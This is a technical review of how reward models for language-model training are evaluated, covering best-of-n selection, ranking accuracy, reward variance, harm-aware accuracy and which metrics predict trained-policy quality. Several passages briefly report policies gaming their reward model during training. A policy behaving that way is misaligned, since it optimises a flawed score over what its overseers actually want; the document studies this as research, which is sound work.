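If reward and true quality are jointly normal, a response whose reward is z standard deviations above average has a true quality that is, on average, ρ × z standard deviations above average. The highest of 16 normal draws averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so picking the best of 16 responses by reward raises true quality by an expected 1.77 × ρ standard deviations. For any n, the expected gain is ρ times the gain from picking the response with the highest true quality.

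An accuracy of 75% means that arcsin(ρ) = π/4, so ρ = 0.71. With n = 16, the gain is 1.25 standard deviations instead of 1.77.

| Ranking accuracy | ρ | Gain at n = 4 | Gain at n = 16 | Gain at n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| 75% | 0.71 | 0.73 | 1.25 | 1.66 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.68 | 2.23 |
| 100% | 1 | 1.03 | 1.77 | 2.34 |

Picking the best of 64 responses with a reward model that is 75% accurate improves quality less than picking the best of 16 with a perfect one. Accuracy here means how often the reward model ranks the truly better response higher when two responses are drawn at random from the policy. Benchmark accuracy can differ a lot from this, because benchmark pairs may come from several language models and the labels contain mistakes.

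Wen and colleagues use the same noise model but leave the accuracy as an integral, which they solve numerically and which equals the arcsine formula. They focus mainly on the share of the apparent gain that is real. This share is ρ², the variance of true quality divided by the variance of quality plus noise. At 75% accuracy it is one half, so with n = 16 the reward model's score rises by 2.50 standard deviations of true quality, while true quality rises by 1.25. The winner's score overstates its quality because selection favours responses whose noise happens to raise their scores, as well as good responses.

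Some of the reward models tested fell well off this predicted curve. Pairs of proxy and gold rewards with similar accuracy behaved quite differently as n grew. Real errors have more structure than independent noise, and the best-of-n test can detect that structure while ranking accuracy can't.

### Errors at the top and errors at the bottom

Suppose true quality is normally distributed and two reward models both score every response in the better half above every response in the worse half. The first orders the better half perfectly but scores the worse half at random, while the second orders the worse half perfectly but scores the better half at random. In a quarter of all pairs, both responses are in the randomly scored half. Each reward model gets half of those pairs wrong, so both have a ranking accuracy of 87.5%. The table compares their gains with those of a third reward model that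 has the same accuracy but whose errors are independent noise.

| n | Perfect selection | Independent noise | Random among poor responses | Random among good responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.63 | 1.77 | 0.80 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 2.17 | 2.34 | 0.80 |

At n = 2 the first two reward models are tied. Best-of-2 compares one pair, with each mistake weighted by how much quality it loses, and the two models' mistakes lose the same amount on average. The noisy reward model does a little better because more of its mistakes are on close pairs. By n = 16 the first reward model does almost as well as a perfect one, since a sample of 16 almost always contains a response from the better half. The second has levelled off at 0.80, the average quality of the better half. More samples don't help because it separates the better half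 from the worse half but can't rank responses within the better half.

As n grows, the selected response comes from a thinner slice of top-scoring responses. It comes from the top 1% of scores 4% of the time at n = 4, 15% at n = 16 and 47% at n = 64. *Whether or Where?* uses these probabilities to show that if two reward models have the same Q(u) everywhere except in the top 1% of scores, their results can differ by at most 4% of the range of true quality at n = 4, but by up to 47% at n = 64. A developer who tests with 4 samples and deploys with 64 has therefore barely tested the range of scores that will supply nearly half of the selected responses.

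Errors among the highest-scored responses can also do serious harm while barely lowering ranking accuracy. If the policy gives dangerous medical advice 1% of the time and the reward model scores that advice above everything else, best-of-64 returns it 47% of the time. But only about 2% of random pairs include one such response and one ordinary one, so ranking accuracy falls by at most 2 points. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) makes the general point that a small pairwise error does not guarantee a small loss of expected true reward.

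*Chasing the Tail* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about training with a KL penalty, where errors among high-value responses do far more damage than errors among poor ones. A result from Wen and colleagues seems to conflict with this. They measured ranking accuracy separately on pairs from different parts of the quality range, and accuracy on pairs of a middling and a poor response best predicted best-of-n performance. They suggest that best-of-n optimises less aggressively than reinforcement learning, so accuracy at the very top matters less. This is hard to reconcile with their n of 1,280, at which the winner almost always comes from the top 1% of scores. Flipping labels at random may have made their reward models worse across the whole range, and pairs of middling and poor responses may have given the clearest measure of this general noise.

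### Benchmarks with one winner and several losers

Several benchmarks use the best-of-n format without sampling from a particular policy. They give the reward model a fixed list with one winner and some losers, and it passes only if it scores the winner above every loser. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) is a large benchmark of this kind, with 2,109 lists for helpfulness and 1,677 for harmlessness. Each list has two to five losers. The responses come from 14 language models, and GPT-4 rated the responses to decide the winners.

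No reward model tested did better on lists than on pairs, and the average drop was 17.5 percentage points. On helpfulness, Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 83.8% on pairs to 70.5% on lists, and Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B fell from 78.1% to 62.7%. Scores on lists were also more spread out, which makes reward models easier to tell apart.

Much of the drop from pairs to lists is expected, because guessing gets 50% on pairs but only 25% on lists with three losers. A lower score on lists therefore doesn't by itself show that a reward model is especially weak at picking the best response. Reward models that do about equally well on pairs but differ on lists are stronger evidence. On harmlessness, ArmoRM and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 66.3% and 66.1% on pairs but 49.7% and 29.9% on lists. That gap may also have another explanation, since ArmoRM gives each response a score, while Gemini acted as a judge comparing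 responses. Zhou and colleagues note that such judges sometimes gave neutral answers on harmful material because of their safety policies.

The accuracy of the labels also limits what a list can show. In a check of 200 pairs, GPT-4 agreed with human annotators on 75.4% of helpfulness pairs and 78.0% of harmlessness pairs. People also disagree with each other, so not every mismatch is an error. But a single wrong label can cause a reward model to be marked wrong on a whole list.

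In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) wrote prompts that each suit one of four responses in different styles. One prompt, for example, asks for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another asks for an explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop. Among 24 reward models, the best accuracy was 69.97% on pairs and 49.27% on lists of four. Zhou and Li conclude that accuracy on pairs does not necessarily carry over to lists. Their figures give this little support, because the 11 reward models in their main comparison rank in the same order on both measures. The leader on pairs got 49.16% on lists, but would have got 34% if its three comparisons per list had been independent, so its errors cluster on certain lists. A developer choosing a reward model would learn little from the lists beyond what the pairs already showed.

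The format has also spread to images and video. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Judge Once*, had people rank eight responses to each of 240 prompts with images, then drew four of the eight for each test. GPT-5 picked the best response 87.1% of the time, and their own 4-billion-parameter reward model did so 62.5% of the time. On 495 questions about videos, GPT-5 scored 50.1% and their model 50.7%. The video rankings come from about 94,000 comparisons that contained many cycles, in which people preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. An algorithm removed the cycles by discarding 22% of the links between responses, so which response counts as best sometimes depends partly on which links it discarded.

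RewardBench 2 also consists mainly of best-of-4 tests, with 1,865 samples by the count in *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026). Pass-or-fail scoring removes the only part of the original test that depended on how much better one response was than another. Yang and colleagues have a full human ranking of the responses, yet a reward model that picks the second best gets the same zero as one that picks the worst. Recording the true quality of the response the reward model picked would make the size of the difference count again, but it requires a rating for every response, not just the identity of the best one.

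## Why can a reward model that ranks well train a poor policy?

Best-of-n needs only a correct ranking, but policy-gradient training also depends on the spacing between scores. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a perfectly accurate reward model can improve a policy more slowly than a much less accurate one. They attribute the difference to reward variance, which measures how widely a reward model spreads its scores over the responses a given policy is likely to produce.

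### How reward variance limits the speed of training

For one prompt, reward variance is the average squared distance between a response's score and the policy's average score. It also equals half the average squared margin between two responses, y and y′, drawn at random from the policy:

reward variance = ½ × average of (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²

Ranking accuracy depends only on the sign of each margin, and reward variance depends only on its size.

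A language model computes numbers called logits and converts them into probabilities. Raising a response's logit makes it more likely at the expense of the others. In the simplest case, where every response has its own logit, policy gradient changes that logit at a rate of

probability of the response × (its score − the policy's average score)

The table applies this rule to models A and B from the earlier example, which both correctly rank three responses worth 10, 9 and 0. Initially, the policy gives the best response 1% of the time, the middle one 49% and the worst 50%.

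| | Best | Middle | Worst | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A's score | 10 | 9 | 0 | 20.3 |
| Change in logit under model A | +0.05 | +2.20 | −2.26 | |
| Model B's score | 10 | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Change in logit under model B | +0.09 | +0.20 | −0.30 | |

Model B's scores for the two common responses are only 1 point apart, so training shifts probability between them slowly. The policy's average true value at first rises about nine times as fast under model A. If the policy gave all three responses equally often, the reward variance would be 20.2 for both models. Reward variance therefore depends on both the reward model and the policy, so a benchmark that tests the reward model alone can't measure it.

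In this simple case, the average score can't rise faster than the reward variance. When the variance is close to zero, the training objective is nearly flat: small changes to the policy in any direction barely affect the average score, so the gradient is tiny. A tiny gradient could in principle grow quickly once training starts. Razin and colleagues prove that it doesn't, because low variance also makes the higher derivatives of the objective small. For any language model that produces its words through the usual softmax function, they show that

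time to raise the average reward by a set amount ≥ C × V^(−1/3)

V is the starting policy's reward variance, averaged over the training prompts. C depends on the size of the rise, the KL penalty, the maximum response length and how strongly the network's weights affect its logits. If V falls by a factor of 1,000, the minimum time grows by a factor of 10. The bound applies to both the gold reward and the reward model's scores.

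The inequality guarantees that training is slow when reward variance is low, but not that it is fast when variance is high. *MMR1* (2025), a paper on training models to reason about images and text, offers a partial converse. It proves that, for a basic form of policy gradient, the expected improvement on a prompt is at least proportional to the prompt's reward variance. However, this improvement is in the training reward, which may not reflect what people want. Some developers already use variance to choose prompts. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) describes methods that drop prompts the policy almost always or almost never solves, and others that sample prompts in proportion to their reward variance.

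### Perfect accuracy with arbitrarily slow training

Razin and colleagues then prove that, for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model under which the gold reward takes arbitrarily long to rise. Their reward model ranks the responses correctly but keeps all the scores between 0 and 1/T. Training takes longer as T increases.

A second reward model, used for comparison, gives 1 to a single good response and almost 0 to all the others, which it ranks in reverse order. With 1,000 possible responses, its accuracy is at most 0.2%. Yet training on it raises the gold reward quickly, and how long this takes depends on how often the starting policy already gives the good response. Both results assume exact gradients and a separate logit for every response.

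Squeezing every score equally only changes the unit, and multiplying the scores by T would undo it. But a reward model could squeeze only the scores of likely responses and give a very high score to a response that the policy almost never produces. Its scores would then cover a wide range while the variance for this policy stayed low. Razin and colleagues also multiplied all the scores in preliminary experiments and saw the same trends as before. They suggest that when the variance is low, noise dominates gradients estimated from samples, and multiplying the scores amplifies that noise.

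At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models lead to fast training and others to slow training. The theorem doesn't imply that accurate reward models are worse.

### The experiment on Pythia

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, on prompts from UltraFeedback. They used ArmoRM, a public reward model, as the gold reward and trained five reward models on its preferences. The five differed in the share of training prompts whose response pairs came from the starting policy (on-policy pairs). The remaining pairs were UltraFeedback's own responses, which other models had written (off-policy pairs).

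The sixth reward model was ArmoRM with its scores multiplied by 0.001 on half of the training prompts. The scaling preserved every ranking but left almost no signal on those prompts.

| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% on-policy pairs | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% on-policy pairs | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
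| 25% on-policy pairs | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% on-policy pairs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Flattened ArmoRM | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM (gold reward) | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training used RLOO, a policy gradient method that compares each sampled response with the others for the same prompt. There were two samples per prompt, so the size of each update was proportional to the margin between their rewards.

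The flattened model raised the gold reward much more slowly than the less accurate models did. For the first couple of epochs, training on one of the learned reward models raised the gold reward more than training on the gold reward itself did. After one epoch, which in this software covers half the prompts, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.834 with reward variance and −0.283 with on-policy accuracy. The best predictor was the average of reward variance and accuracy (on-policy and off-policy together), with a correlation of 0.940.

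These correlations come from only six reward models, so a correlation of 0.834 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.07 to 0.98. The comparison with accuracy is weaker still, because variance and on-policy accuracy have a correlation of 0.999 among the five trained reward models. Only the flattened model separates them, and the researchers built it to do so. The experiment confirms that a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy slowly, but it doesn't show how often low variance causes this problem in the accurate reward models that developers train in practice.

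Razin and colleagues repeated the experiment on the smaller Pythia-1B. The table gives correlations after one epoch.

| Experiment | Variance and training reward | Variance and gold reward | On-policy accuracy and gold reward | Variance with accuracy, and gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.98 | 0.83 | −0.28 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, first fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
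| Pythia-1B, different gold reward | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B, different scaling of scores | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.81 |

In every version, variance predicted how fast the reward model's own score would rise, but it was a much weaker predictor of the gold reward on Pythia-1B.

The last row concerns how the researchers put reward models on a common scale. In the other experiments, they divided each model's scores by their standard deviation over 5,000 responses to 500 prompts. The total variance is then 1, so reward variance is roughly the share that comes from differences between responses to the same prompt. For ArmoRM, this share is 26%, and the rest comes from differences between prompts. But a reward model trained on pairs has an arbitrary zero point for each prompt. Adding a different constant to each prompt's scores would lower the measured reward variance without changing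 any margin.

For the last row, they divided the scores by the typical spread within a prompt, so every reward model had the same average variance during training. The variances from before this scaling still predicted how much the training reward rose. Average variance can't explain that, because it was now equal across the models. How the variance is distributed across prompts may matter, or variance may correlate with some other property that makes a reward easy to learn.

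Comparing policies after shorter training also favours reward models with high variance. Over longer training, the gold reward levelled off sooner under the learned reward models than under ArmoRM itself, and it could fall as the policy gamed the reward. Accurate reward models usually reached a given gold reward at a lower KL divergence from the starting policy. A developer who can train for longer may therefore prefer an accurate reward model with less variance.

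### Accuracy on whose responses?

The same experiment shows why a single accuracy figure can be misleading. Of the five reward models, the one trained only on UltraFeedback's responses was the most accurate on those responses (76.2%) and the least accurate on the policy's own (58.7%). The ranking was reversed for the one trained only on the policy's responses. During policy-gradient training, the reward model scores only what the policy produces, so its accuracy on those responses (on-policy accuracy) is more relevant. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with high off-policy but low on-policy accuracy trained poor policies and tended to cause reward gaming.

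Mixing the two kinds of data avoided most of the trade-off. With half of each, off-policy accuracy was only 0.4 percentage points below its maximum and on-policy accuracy only 2 points below its own. But on-policy accuracy goes out of date as training changes the policy's responses, so a figure measured on the starting policy best describes the beginning of training.

Public benchmarks mostly measure a reward model's accuracy on prompts the policy isn't trained on and responses written by other models. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) compared accuracy on the training prompts with accuracy on RewardBench 2. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted the trained policies' quality much less well than accuracy on the training prompts did, and it correlated negatively with quality. Different labelling standards can't explain this result, because the researchers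 relabelled the preferences in both sets with the same gold reward.

### High variance can be wrong variance

Reward variance doesn't measure whether better responses get higher scores. A reward model that assigned scores at random or ranked every pair backwards could still have high variance.

The formula for training with a KL penalty shows how spread and correctness combine. When β is large, so that the policy moves only a little, training raises the average score by about

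reward variance / β

and raises the average gold reward by about

covariance of score and gold reward / β

The covariance between the reward model's scores and gold reward is their correlation multiplied by both standard deviations. A wider spread of scores therefore increases the gain in gold reward only if the two correlate positively among the policy's own responses. If the correlation is negative, a wider spread makes the policy worse faster. *Learning from Failures* (2026) found in small simulations that the policy's gain in training reward over supervised fine-tuning tracked reward variance, but the simulations didn't involve a mistaken reward model.

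Razin and colleagues trained six starting policies with each of four public reward models. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every policy and the lowest on-policy accuracy. Its own score also rose the most in all six cases. The table shows the rise in gold reward.

| Starting policy | Under RM-Gemma-2B (highest variance) | Under the reward model with the highest on-policy accuracy | Best of the four |
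|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.108 | 0.173 | 0.176 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.274 | 0.278 and 0.320 (tie) | 0.320 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.101 | 0.124 | 0.124 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.094 | 0.131 | 0.167 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.243 | 0.272 | 0.272 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.094 | 0.099 | 0.099 |

RM-Gemma-2B came last for four policies and third for the other two. Choosing the reward model with the highest on-policy accuracy would have given the best policy, or one within the margin of error, in every case except Pythia-2.8B and perhaps the tie. Some of the gaps are tiny, especially in the last row. The paper correctly emphasises that the most accurate reward model was not always the best, but on-policy accuracy was still a better guide than variance among these ordinary reward models.

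No single reward model was best for all six policies. Razin and colleagues prove that the best reward model can differ between two starting policies even when both have the same average gold reward. Suppose one reward model gives a high score only to good response P, and another only to good response Q. A policy that already produces P fairly often will improve quickly under the first model and hardly at all under the second, since it almost never produces Q. The result is reversed for a policy that often produces Q.

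It's unclear how far this applies to GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of each group's scores. That division would restore full-sized updates on the prompts where the researchers had flattened ArmoRM's scores. They didn't test GRPO with the flattened ArmoRM, but they did repeat part of the experiment with public reward models using GRPO. GRM-Gemma-2-2B, which had the lowest variance, produced the highest gold reward for two of the three policies, although the differences were within the margin of error for one of those two.

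### Errors that slow training and errors that speed it up

Reward variance summarises all the scores in one number, so it doesn't distinguish between mistakes. Shang and colleagues examine errors in the scores of individual responses and classify them as harmful, benign or beneficial according to their effect on how fast the gold reward rises.

Two kinds of error are mostly harmless. If a poor response gets the wrong score but still scores below the policy's average, training makes it less likely anyway. An error on a response that the policy almost never gives also has little effect at first, because the size of each update depends on the response's probability. But in the theorem, how rare a response must be for its error to stay harmless depends on training time. That probability threshold shrinks exponentially as training continues, so a rare response with a very high score can eventually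 dominate the policy's output.

The best-known harmful error is a high score for a bad response, which can lead to reward gaming. A middling score for a bad response can also do harm. If the policy often produces that response and the response scores above average, training will make it even more common and slow the move towards better ones.

The same mechanism explains how a scoring error can help. Shang and colleagues simulated a policy with five responses. One is excellent, with a true value of 1, but the policy gives it only 5% of the time. A mediocre response worth 0.8 appears 50% of the time, and three bad responses worth −1 appear 15% of the time each. The table shows the initial change in each logit, first with the true values as scores and then with the mediocre response wrongly scored −1.

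| Response | Probability | True value | Change in logit with true values | Change in logit with the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 5% | 1 | +0.050 | +0.095 |
| Mediocre | 50% | 0.8 | +0.400 | −0.050 |
| Each bad response | 15% | −1 | −0.150 | −0.015 |

With the true values, the mediocre response's logit rises eight times as fast as the excellent one's, because the policy gives the mediocre response ten times as often. The excellent response becomes less likely at first. The policy soon gives the mediocre response almost every time, so nearly all its samples have the same score and provide little training signal. With the error, only the excellent response scores above average, so its probability starts rising immediately.

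Choosing the reward with the higher initial variance would have been the wrong choice here. The variance starts at 0.82 with the true values and 0.19 with the error, but training on the true values stalls because the variance collapses later, once the policy has settled on the mediocre response. Shang and colleagues note that the earlier finding about initial variance therefore can't explain their result.

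They prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the excellent response is rare enough, but the guaranteed advantage grows slowly. If the excellent response starts with probability p, the minimum time with the true values grows as p^(−14/13), while the maximum time with the error grows as 1/p. Making the excellent response 1,000 times rarer therefore raises the ratio between these two bounds by a factor of only 1.7. The proof also assumes that learning about one response doesn't directly affect the others. If the mediocre and excellent responses are similar enough, raising the probability of one also raises the probability of the other, and giving the mediocre response some credit may be necessary.

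Model B's score of 1 for a response worth 9 is an error of this kind. Once a policy gives the middle response almost every time, the best response beats the average by about 9 points on model B's scores and by only 1 on model A's, so model B would speed up the move from the middle response to the best one. But underrating a mediocre response helps only if the policy can move on to a better one. In the earlier example, the KL penalty kept the policy from giving the best response often, so the middle response was the main source of improvement, and model B trained the worse policy.

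The same trade-off appeared in instruction following when Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on prompts with two added constraints. In one case, the response had to start with a verb, and each word had to begin with the next letter of the alphabet. Some runs gave half the reward for satisfying one constraint, and others gave no reward unless the response satisfied both. When one constraint was much easier than the other, partial credit could leave the policy satisfying only the easy one. Without partial credit, the policy learned both constraints in about half the runs and neither in the other half.

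### Harm-aware accuracy

This classification suggests a way to improve ranking accuracy. Besides correctly ranked pairs, harm-aware accuracy accepts any pair in which the rejected response scores below the policy's average on that prompt:

score of rejected response < max(score of chosen response, policy's average score)

Suppose the reward model scores the chosen response 1 and the rejected one 2. The ranking is wrong, but if the policy's responses average 3, training will tend to make both responses less likely, so the mistake may not matter. If the average is 1.5, training will favour the rejected response, and the pair counts as an error. Shang and colleagues estimate the average from 10 sampled responses per prompt. They also test versions of both measures that give more weight to pairs of responses the policy is likely to produce.

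The harm-aware measure can be too lenient if the policy's own responses score higher than everything in the test set, because every pair then counts as correct, including pairs where the reward model undervalues an excellent response. If the policy is weak and its average score is very low, the extra condition almost never applies and the measure reduces to ordinary accuracy.

To compare the measures, Shang and colleagues trained four policies with each of 13 reward models on UltraFeedback prompts, using ArmoRM as the gold reward. The table gives the rank correlation between each measure and the gain in gold reward, calculated from the paper's results for individual reward models.

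| Policy | Accuracy | Harm-aware accuracy | Weighted accuracy | Weighted harm-aware accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.12 | about 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.33 |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.21 | −0.19 | −0.07 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

Harm-aware accuracy did better on the two Llama models and made almost no difference on the others. For Qwen, a base model with no instruction training, it was identical to ordinary accuracy for most of the reward models. With 13 reward models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.56 to be clearly distinguishable from zero, and none of these correlations does. Shang and colleagues conclude that reliable evaluation remains an open problem and that adjusting ranking accuracy may not be enough.

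Harm-aware accuracy looks better as a way to pick one reward model. For the two Llama policies, the most accurate reward model produced 26% and 18% less improvement than the best of the 13, while the one with the highest harm-aware accuracy was the best both times. But on OLMo, the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy fell 22% short of the best, compared with 16% for the most accurate one. All of these differences depend on the order of only two reward models, so they are weak evidence for a general advantage.

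Neither accuracy nor harm-aware accuracy predicted how poorly InternLM2-1.8B-Reward would train some policies. Its accuracy was 82.8%, sixth of the 13 reward models, and its harm-aware accuracy was 85.0%, in the middle of the group. It trained the best policy from OLMo but the worst from each of the other three starting policies. On Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, it lowered the gold reward by 1.95, while every other reward model raised it by between 0.35 and 0.46. A GPT-4 judge preferred the trained policy's responses to the starting policy's only 0.9% of the time. Both measures test fixed pairs of responses, so neither shows what a policy will start to produce as it trains for a high score.

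### The accuracy paradox

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, reported that the best policies in all three tasks they tested came from reward models of moderate accuracy, not the most accurate ones. They trained separate reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness on a dataset of long answers to ambiguous factual questions. They stopped training at different points to get accuracies from 49% to 69% for relevance, 64% to 77% for factuality and 44% to 70% for completeness. They then used these reward models to train three sizes of T5, an older family of language models.

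Evidence is mixed on whether reward variance explains why an accurate reward model can train a poor policy. For relevance and completeness, the reward model that trained the best policy gave more variable rewards than the most accurate one, but for factuality it gave less variable rewards. The rewards were measured over the course of training, so their variance reflects differences between prompts and changes in the policy as well as differences between responses to the same prompt. Chen and colleagues suggest that very accurate reward models lead to overfitting, but they didn't test this separately.

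The way success was measured could also explain why the most accurate reward model didn't train the best policy. Other reward models scored the trained policies, and their accuracies were 69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9%, barely above those of the best reward models used for training, so they may miss small differences in quality. Chance could also produce the pattern. If ten reward models were equally good for training and the results were noisy, the most accurate one would produce the top-scoring policy only one time in ten, and the winner would usually be a model with moderate accuracy.

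Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results cover one dataset, one family of language models and one reward model architecture. Later work supports the weaker claim that higher accuracy doesn't guarantee a better policy, but it doesn't support aiming for moderate accuracy. The theorem by Razin and colleagues allows for good and bad reward models at almost every level of accuracy. Shang and colleagues tested 13 reward models with accuracies from 78% to 86%, and the second most accurate trained the best policy from three of the four starting points.

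## Which metrics predict the quality of the trained policy?

Shang and colleagues tested four versions of ranking accuracy, and none had a rank correlation above about 0.4 with the improvement in the policy. Other studies have reported correlations as high as 0.87. These studies all score a set of reward models on a metric, use each model to train a policy or select a policy's responses, and then check whether better scores went with better results. The correlation depends heavily on which reward models the researchers include and how they use them.

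### Ten versions of one reward model

Wen and colleagues made the broadest comparison of metrics, using the ten reward models from their best-of-n test, which were trained on data with different shares of flipped labels. All ten started from Llama 3 8B Instruct, which was also the policy. The researchers used both best-of-n with 1,280 responses and PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common policy-gradient method, without a KL penalty.

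The quantity to predict is policy regret. In its formal definition, the policy's gold reward is compared with the best and worst that any policy could achieve within the same limit on KL divergence. Nobody can compute those extremes for a language model, so Wen and colleagues used the same share of the possible gain as in their best-of-n test, which they call the normalised drop ratio:

normalised drop ratio = (gold reward after optimising the reward model − starting gold reward) / (gold reward after optimising the gold reward − starting gold reward)

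A higher ratio is better, despite the name. With best-of-n, the ratio can't exceed 1, because selecting responses by the gold reward itself gives the highest possible gold reward. It can exceed 1 with PPO, since training on the gold reward doesn't always find the best policy. It can also fall below 0 if training makes the policy worse. Wen and colleagues saw more extreme values under PPO, which makes PPO's results harder to predict.

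They first measured ranking accuracy on the response pairs in RewardBench. The Spearman correlation, which compares only rank orders, between accuracy and the ratio was 0.753 for best-of-n and 0.610 for PPO. They also checked where the most accurate reward model's policy placed among the nine policies that weren't based on the gold reward. The average of 1 divided by its place was 0.63 for best-of-n and 0.52 for PPO, while a random pick would average 0.31. Accuracy was therefore useful for choosing a reward model, but the most accurate one often didn't give the best policy.

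Next, they sampled five new responses to each prompt and compared several metrics. The table gives each metric's Spearman correlation with the normalised drop ratio.

| Metric | What it uses from the reward model | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, two responses per prompt | Order | 0.635 | 0.642 |
| Accuracy, all pairs among five responses | Order | 0.656 | 0.671 |
| Spearman correlation with gold reward | Order | 0.664 | 0.680 |
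| Kendall correlation with gold reward | Order | 0.665 | 0.686 |
| ξ correlation with gold reward | Order | 0.677 | 0.688 |
| Gold rank of the top-scoring response | Order | 0.650 | 0.675 |
| NDCG, which gives the top ranks more weight | Order | 0.655 | 0.658 |
| Best-of-5 gain in gold reward | Order | 0.666 | 0.670 |
| Pearson correlation with gold reward | Spacing | 0.663 | 0.685 |
| Expected calibration error (ECE) | Size of margins | 0.173 | 0.063 |

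All the metrics except ECE performed about equally well. Their figures differed by less than 0.05, and drawing a new set of test responses typically moved each figure by 0.01 to 0.05. The Pearson correlation uses the spacing between scores but did no better than the Spearman correlation, which uses only their order.

The ξ coefficient came first in both columns, though by a negligible amount. To compute it, an evaluator sorts the responses by gold reward and adds up the absolute differences between the reward model's ranks for consecutive responses. A reward model that ranked everything backwards would produce equally small differences, so it would get the same ξ as a perfect one. This flaw presumably did no harm here because flipping some of the labels made the reward models noisier without reversing their rankings.

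### What flipped labels can and can't test

A flipped label trains the reward model to score the worse response higher. Because the flips are random, they affect all kinds of prompts and responses, so a reward model trained on more of them is roughly a noisier version of the same model. This noise damages both order and spacing, so any metric sensitive to it will rank the ten reward models in much the same way. None of the ten is like model B, which ranks three responses perfectly but gets the spacing badly wrong. The experiment was therefore unlikely to show that measuring spacing adds anything to measuring order.

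Flipping labels affects the margins mainly by shrinking them all. Suppose everyone prefers the same response in a pair. If a developer flips 10% of the labels, the data look like a 90–10 split, and the margin that fits them is ln 9, or about 2.2. Flipping 30% lowers it to about 0.8. Rescaling the margins this way has a large effect on ECE but none on best-of-n, and in PPO without a KL penalty it mainly changes the size of the updates.

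A second problem with the ECE result is that even a perfect reward model could have a poor ECE. Wen and colleagues compared the probability implied by each margin with how often the reward model agreed with the gold reward, which always prefers the same response in a pair. The gold reward tested against itself would agree 100% of the time, even on pairs with a margin of 0.1, where the Bradley-Terry model predicts 52%. The low correlations are good evidence against using this version of ECE to choose a reward model, but they don't show whether calibration to people's choices would predict the quality of the trained policy.

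Wen and colleagues also built two more sets of reward models, which they tested only with best-of-n. One set used Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and the other used increasing amounts of the training data. Accuracy was a much weaker predictor in the second set, possibly because those reward models were so similar. The correlation of 0.753 therefore partly reflects how widely the ten original reward models differed in quality.

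The strength of the KL penalty also affected the correlation. For PPO, the Spearman correlation between accuracy and outcome was 0.669 with a penalty of 0.05 and 0.627 with a penalty of 0.1. In the same appendix, it was 0.484 without a penalty, although the main experiment gave 0.610 for the same reward models and setting. This 0.13 difference is larger than the gap between any two of the nearly tied metrics in the table.

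### Which pairs make accuracy more useful?

The choice of test pairs affected how well the test predicted policy quality more than the choice of ranking metric did. Pairs of a middling and a poor response were the most useful for predicting best-of-n results, but pairs of a very good and a middling response were the most useful for PPO.

Accuracy on the policy's own responses predicted PPO results slightly better than accuracy on responses from three other language models (0.648 against 0.527 to 0.603), but predicted best-of-n results slightly worse (0.644 against 0.680 to 0.703). Razin and colleagues found a much larger conflict between on-policy and off-policy accuracy. Their reward models learned from different mixtures of responses, whereas Wen and colleagues' ten all learned from the same responses, so a reward model in Wen's set that was accurate on one source was probably accurate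 on the others.

For best-of-n, a reward model's accuracy on mathematics prompts predicted results on mathematics better than its accuracy on other subjects did (a correlation of 0.610, compared with 0.24 to 0.34). For PPO, accuracy on mathematics barely predicted results on mathematics (0.145). This is probably because PPO changes one set of weights for all prompts, so what the policy learns from one subject affects its responses to others, whereas best-of-n handles each prompt separately.

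In simulations with noisy annotators, spending a fixed labeling budget on more responses per prompt, rather than more prompts, made accuracy a better predictor of best-of-n results. The benefit soon shrank when the budget was small, and there was no significant advantage for PPO.

### Policies judged by people

A reward model used as the gold reward may share the mistakes of the reward models under test. Frick and colleagues avoided this problem by asking people to judge the policies. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with each of nine popular reward models and entered the resulting policies in Chatbot Arena (now LMArena). Over six days, users cast 12,190 votes without knowing which models they were comparing.

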